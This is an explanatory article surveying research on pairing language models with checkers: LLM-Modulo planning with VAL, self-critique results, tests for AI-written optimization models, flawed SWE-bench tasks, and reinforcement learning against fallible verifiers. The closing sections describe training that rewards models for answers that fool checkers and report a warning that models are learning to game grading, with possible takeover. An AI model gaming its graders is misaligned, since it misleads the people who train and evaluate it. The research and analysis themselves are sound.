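Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models could neither plan nor check plans by themselves. GPT-4 solved only about 35% of their 600 Blocksworld problems. They proposed using such models as a source of ideas, in a loop they called LLM-Modulo:

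1. The language model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. Several checkers, called critics, examine it. Hard critics such as VAL test whether the plan would work. Soft critics, which can be language models, judge things like style.
3. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again.

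People stay out of this loop. Their job is to check the description of the possible actions beforehand, since the critics rely on it.

Any plan the system returns satisfies the hard critics, however bad the language model is. But the system can only return plans the model generates, so a failed search doesn't show that no plan exists. DENDRAL had the opposite combination, a complete generator and a fallible checker.

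With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of package-delivery problems. It solved only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, which are the same puzzles with misleading names for the actions, because the model rarely proposed a workable plan. In the other cases the user got no plan, which is safer than an invalid one.

### Models that criticise their own plans

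Many researchers hoped that a model could also do the critic's job. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, giving GPT-4 100 problems of each of four kinds. Two of these were the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, in which the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour.

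| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 as its own critic | Sound checker names the first error | Sound checker, same question up to 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

In a separate measurement, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. The loop therefore discarded correct answers and ended on later, worse ones. Retrying can make up for occasional false rejections, but not for a checker that rejects almost every correct answer. GPT-4 also approved many wrong answers in the Game of 24, where 28% of the 1,136 solutions it accepted were incorrect.

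Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism mattered little, since asking the same question repeatedly worked about as well. Blocksworld is an exception, with 87% accuracy when the checker identified the first error and 60% when it reported only that the plan was wrong.

The repeated attempts were far from independent. If every Blocksworld problem had a 40% chance of success on each attempt, 15 attempts would solve 99.95% of them. GPT-4 solved 68%, so some problems must have been much harder for it than others.

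Self-criticism worked much better on slightly newer models. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Pro to check plans much as VAL does, by taking each action in turn, looking up its conditions, checking them and writing down the resulting state. Blocksworld accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model voted five times on each plan, close to the 91.5% it reached with VAL as the critic. On a harder set of problems, self-criticism raised accuracy from 56% to 80%, but only to 57% when the prompt left out the rules and the step-by-step procedure. In most of its remaining mistakes, the model accepted an invalid plan.

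Models have since become much better at planning too. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. The title of the 2024 proposal is out of date, but its advice about checking still applies. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL because a language model's plans are not guaranteed to be valid.

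Some recent results are worse. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that four models failed most problems needing only 2 to 30 actions. Their most common mistake was to include an action whose preconditions were not met, and a validator can block such actions.

A validator can catch only the errors that its description of the world covers. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes this point about filters that correct a robot's actions as it moves, and the same is true of VAL. If the description omits the fact that a block is too heavy for the hand, VAL will approve a plan to lift it.

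### Testing optimization models that AI wrote

Suppose a firm has to deliver at least 100 parcels as cheaply as possible. A van trip carries 20 parcels and costs $10, a truck trip carries 50 and costs $40, and the firm can make at most three van trips. A language model can translate the problem into equations and inequalities, and a program called a solver finds the cheapest plan, which is three van trips and one truck trip for $70. The solver is very reliable, but it solves the problem as the model wrote it. If the model writes "at least three van trips", the solver returns five van trips for $50, which is the cheapest plan under that constraint but exceeds the firm's limit.

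Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, look for such mistakes without knowing the right answer. They change the numbers, solve the problem again and check whether the result moves in a way that a correct translation allows. Their tests include:

- Raising a limit must never make the best result worse.
- If every requirement drops to zero and the problem contains only costs, the best plan must cost nothing.
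- Making an activity extremely expensive must have the same effect as forbidding it, provided that the problem can be solved without it.
- If two activities play the same role, swapping all their numbers must leave the result unchanged.

The first test catches the mistake about the vans. Raising the limit from three to six should lower the cost or leave it unchanged, but in the faulty version the cost rises from $50 to $60.

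Li and Hai call these tests sound because a correct translation never fails them. A wrong translation may still pass them all, whereas VAL, which is sound in the opposite sense, never passes a wrong plan.

They also prove that some errors are undetectable. Doubling every cost leaves the same plan cheapest, so the error is harmless and no test of this kind can detect it. An extra constraint goes undetected if it makes no difference at any of the values tried, though it could matter at others. If one cost is in cents and the rest are in dollars, the translation passes every test that changes one number at a time. Only the swapping test can detect this mistake, and only if another activity plays the same role.

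In experiments, the tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct translations. An older method, which raises an alarm when a drastic change to a limit barely affects the result, wrongly flagged 54.9% of them because many correct problems contain a limit too loose to affect the result.

The drawback is that the tests miss many errors. In 6,947 translations with one deliberate error each, the tests detected 44.5% of the errors when a trusted statement of the problem was available and 29.2% when it wasn't. Without that statement, they found none of the 846 missing constraints, because nothing in the translation showed that a constraint should have been there.

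A language model used as a judge caught more errors than the tests but also flagged some correct translations. On a smaller set, DeepSeek-V4-flash, using five votes, flagged 93.2% of the faulty translations and 11.7% of the correct ones. The tests flagged 47.7% of the faulty translations and none of the correct ones. Excluding harmless or undetectable errors, the tests found only one fault that the judge had missed, but they proved 63 of the faults, so confirming those did not require trusting the judge.

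The guarantee of no false alarms holds only if each number in the description is correctly labelled as a limit, a cost and so on. In practice, a language model does the labelling, and a wrong label can make a correct translation fail. Li and Hai examined 155 rejected translations that had produced the right numerical answer. About 23% had real defects, and the rest had failed because of labelling mistakes. In the mislabelled cases, as with a false constraint in CONGEN, the reasoning was valid but started from a false premise.

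### Why software tests miss errors and invent others

Testing a program on every possible input is rarely feasible. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Tests therefore sample a program's behaviour. If a program fails on one input in a thousand, 100 randomly chosen tests will all pass about 90% of the time. Choosing inputs likely to cause trouble helps, but programmers can still overlook the same difficult cases as the program's author, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed.

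Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in real open-source software and pass hidden tests. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws.

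The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the task description. For example, one task described a single problem, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

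OpenAI had picked tasks that its model found difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. But about 82 tasks were flawed, which means that at least 16% of the 500 had flaws even after expert review.

Passing had also become weaker evidence of skill. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, presumably because it had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

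The research organisation METR (2026) studied the opposite error by asking four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, while others broke different parts of the software or failed to fix the problem. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the models could not respond to feedback, as a human programmer normally would.

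Newer benchmarks therefore try to measure what maintainers want. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask whether a maintainer would merge a change, or add it to the project. The coding company Cognition publishes the benchmark and released version 2.0 in October. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an earlier version combined hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote for correctness, style and the project's conventions. The criteria can catch faults that no test would, but someone has to judge whether a change meets them, and METR's 68% suggests that even maintainers often disagree.

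### Models as judges of research

Some questions can't be settled by running a test. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would match 50% of the labels on average, and 60% or more about 4% of the time. If several models were all guessing, the best of them would reach 60% more often than that, so this is weak evidence that any of the models could judge the proposals.

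Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The rerun gives no sign that newer models are better judges, although models had improved greatly at mathematics and programming, where answers are easier to check. It doesn't establish that they are worse, because with only 92 pairs a score can easily be off by ten percentage points.

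### One model as both solver and checker

A model can also write a program that checks its answers. Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* for text that has to follow certain rules, such as an e-mail address. Writing a checker was often easier than writing a valid answer. Three of four models wrote Python checkers that correctly classified all ten sample texts for each rule. With checkers known to be correct, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 78% to 92%.

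Chen and colleagues warn that the answer and the checker may be wrong in the same way. For example, if an email address must have a full stop after the @ sign but the model only requires one somewhere in the address, it could write both the invalid address "a.b@cd" and a checker that accepts it. Shared training data can also cause two separate networks to make the same mistake.

The remedy is to tie at least one of the two to something outside the model. *Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that people should ask whether the specification, as well as the checker, has such a tie. It also notes that common methods can confirm a proposed answer but can't show that no answer is missing, a guarantee that DENDRAL's generator provided.

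In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write both programs and tests, using known correct solutions to judge the tests. The model first learned to write tests that a correct program passes, and then tests that a particular wrong program fails. To answer a new question, it writes several programs and a set of tests, then submits the program that passes the most tests.

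They also calculate how reliable this is. Let α be the chance that a test expects the wrong output, and δ the chance that a valid test exposes a wrong program, taking the wrong program that is hardest to expose. With N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent tests, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

(N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)²/2),

provided that δ is greater than α. For 16 programs with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, it takes 366 tests to bring this limit below 1%. If better tests raise δ to 0.5, 92 are enough. More tests help much less if they all share one misunderstanding, because they are then not independent.

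The experiments used far fewer tests, but better tests still clearly helped. On the TACO programming problems, a small model's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 18.7% when it used its own tests to choose among 16 programs. After training, choosing this way raised its accuracy from 24.1% to 35.4%, a gain of 11 percentage points instead of 4. Adding the example tests supplied with the problems raised accuracy to 39.4%.

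In *VerifierBench* (2026), models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Across nine of the setups tested, between 88% and 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected everything. Testing such a checker on one answer known to be right would expose it. A checker that accepts too much is harder to catch, because someone has to think of the wrong answers it might accept.

### Training a generator against a fallible checker

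Developers use checkers to choose among a model's answers, and also to train models by reinforcement learning. In this training, a model writes many answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that receive a reward. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, that answer receives the same reward as a right one.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects measured error rates. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If a model in training got 300 of 1,000 answers right, this checker would reward about 251 right answers and 235 wrong ones, so 48% of the rewards would go to wrong answers. If only 100 answers were right, the figure would be 78%. Fallible checkers therefore do the most harm on problems the model rarely solves, which are often the ones developers most want it to learn.

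Training can also raise the checker's error rate. In this example, an ordinary attempt earns a reward 49% of the time. If the checker accepts one kind of wrong answer 60% of the time, training will favour that kind over an ordinary attempt, even if the model has no intention to deceive. The share of wrong answers that pass then rises, even though the checker has not changed. Iyengar's formula treats that share as fixed, so a figure measured before training can be far too low afterwards.

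In one experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, 43% of a model's apparent improvement disappeared when researchers reworded its answers. The checker had been rewarding how the answers were written as well as their reasoning.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a much broader warning in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he told a Toronto audience he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The measured error rates support the first part of this argument but provide little evidence about the likelihood of a takeover, which also depends on how models behave outside training and how much power people give them.

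Better checkers reduce the problem. One checker, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers, though it also rejected 39.2% of right ones. Given 1,000 answers, 300 of them right, it would reward about 182 right answers and 14 wrong ones, so about 7% of the rewards would go to wrong answers. However, researchers made the wrong answers in this test by corrupting correct ones, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to recognise. In another comparison, checkers that write out an assessment accepted misleading answers in up to 77.9% of cases, while those that only classify answers remained robust.

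For planning, developers can use a sound checker from the start. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) used VAL's results as a training signal, whereas most earlier projects had used VAL only to filter or repair finished plans. A model trained this way can't pass VAL's check with a plan that breaks the stated rules. It can still learn to exploit a mistake in those rules, so people have to check them before training begins.
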